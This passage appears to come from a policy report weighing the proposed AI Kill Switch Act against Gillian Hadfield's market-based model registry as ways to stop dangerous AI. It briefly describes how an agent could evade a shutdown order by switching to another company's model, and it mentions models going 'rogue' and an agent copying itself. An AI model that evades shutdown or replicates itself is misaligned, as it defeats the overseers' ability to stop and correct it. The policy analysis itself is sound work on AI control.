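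CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* makes the same security objection that Nvidia raised against switches in chips. The Clipper Chip comparison is weaker for this bill than for those switches, because the bill gives the government no key. The Secretary sends an order, and the company operates its own control. A criminal could still forge an order or steal the company's access to the control, so Perez wants a reliable way to verify who sent a stop command and whether they had the authority.

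The law professor Thinh Nguyen writes in the Arizona Daily Star that the program running an agent can be only 20 or 30 lines long, and that if one company cuts off its model, the program can switch to another company's. An order to a single developer would not stop such an agent. Officials would need to reach several developers, or the company hosting the program, but the bill's emergency power extends only to the covered company "at issue". Perez wants the law to cover cloud companies and other firms that host models or carry an agent's requests. This would close part of the gap, but it would also give the government a broader power that it could misuse.

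Thierer's last objection is that American rules don't bind Chinese developers and could put American developers at a disadvantage, as he thinks strict approval rules did with commercial drones. Supporters of the bill reply that a company able to stop its agents can sell them for riskier work and win customers from rivals that can't stop theirs. Both claims are predictions. Building the four controls should cost little compared with developing a model that took $100 million of computing power, but the possibility of a sudden government order could well put off customers abroad, as the June order probably did.

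Reason's article also reports concern that the bill is a hasty reaction to one incident. The bill's drafting date counts against this, though its sponsors did use the incident to promote it. Moran said that AI will keep advancing "and it should", in a statement reproduced in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026).

### Hadfield's legal off switch

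The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed a control that works through markets. In a late 2023 talk, *Building an Off Switch for AI*, she argues that private companies build frontier models because they expect to sell them, and that governments already decide who may take part in a market. She is answering people who think that nobody can stop AI development because governments are too weak and competition is too strong.

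Under her plan, which she developed with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, a country creates a national registry of frontier models. To register a model, its developer confidentially discloses facts such as its size, training data, known abilities, test results and safeguards. The country makes it illegal to sell, give away or buy the services of an unregistered model. If officials discover a serious danger, they remove the model from the registry.

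Buyers would do much of the enforcement. Employers already have to verify that new workers may legally work, and banks have to verify who their customers are, so the government doesn't have to inspect every office. A bank's lawyers would stop it from using an unregistered model because the bank would also be breaking the law. Investors would lose interest in a model that nobody could legally buy.

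The registry would also give officials better evidence. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, they might learn about a model only after something had gone wrong, and would then have to demand documents. They could use a subpoena, which the two House Democrats did not have when they asked OpenAI for its logs of the July attack and were not given them. With a registry, officials would already have a description of the model and could act on a newly discovered weakness without waiting for an incident.

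Deregistration works slowly. It takes away a model's customers and revenue but does not stop a program that is already running, and it would not have affected OpenAI's internal model, which had no customers. Hadfield concedes that criminals would ignore it, but points out that the police could then at least prosecute them. A registry that could remove a model for any reason would also raise the same fear of abuse as an emergency order, and removal could last much longer.

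Her proposal suits a danger that develops over months, such as a model that turns out to help untrained people make weapons. A developer that refuses to withdraw a profitable product has more to fear from losing its whole legal market than from a fine of a few hours' revenue. But stopping an agent that is already copying itself requires a control that someone can use immediately, and a legal duty to build and test that control beforehand.
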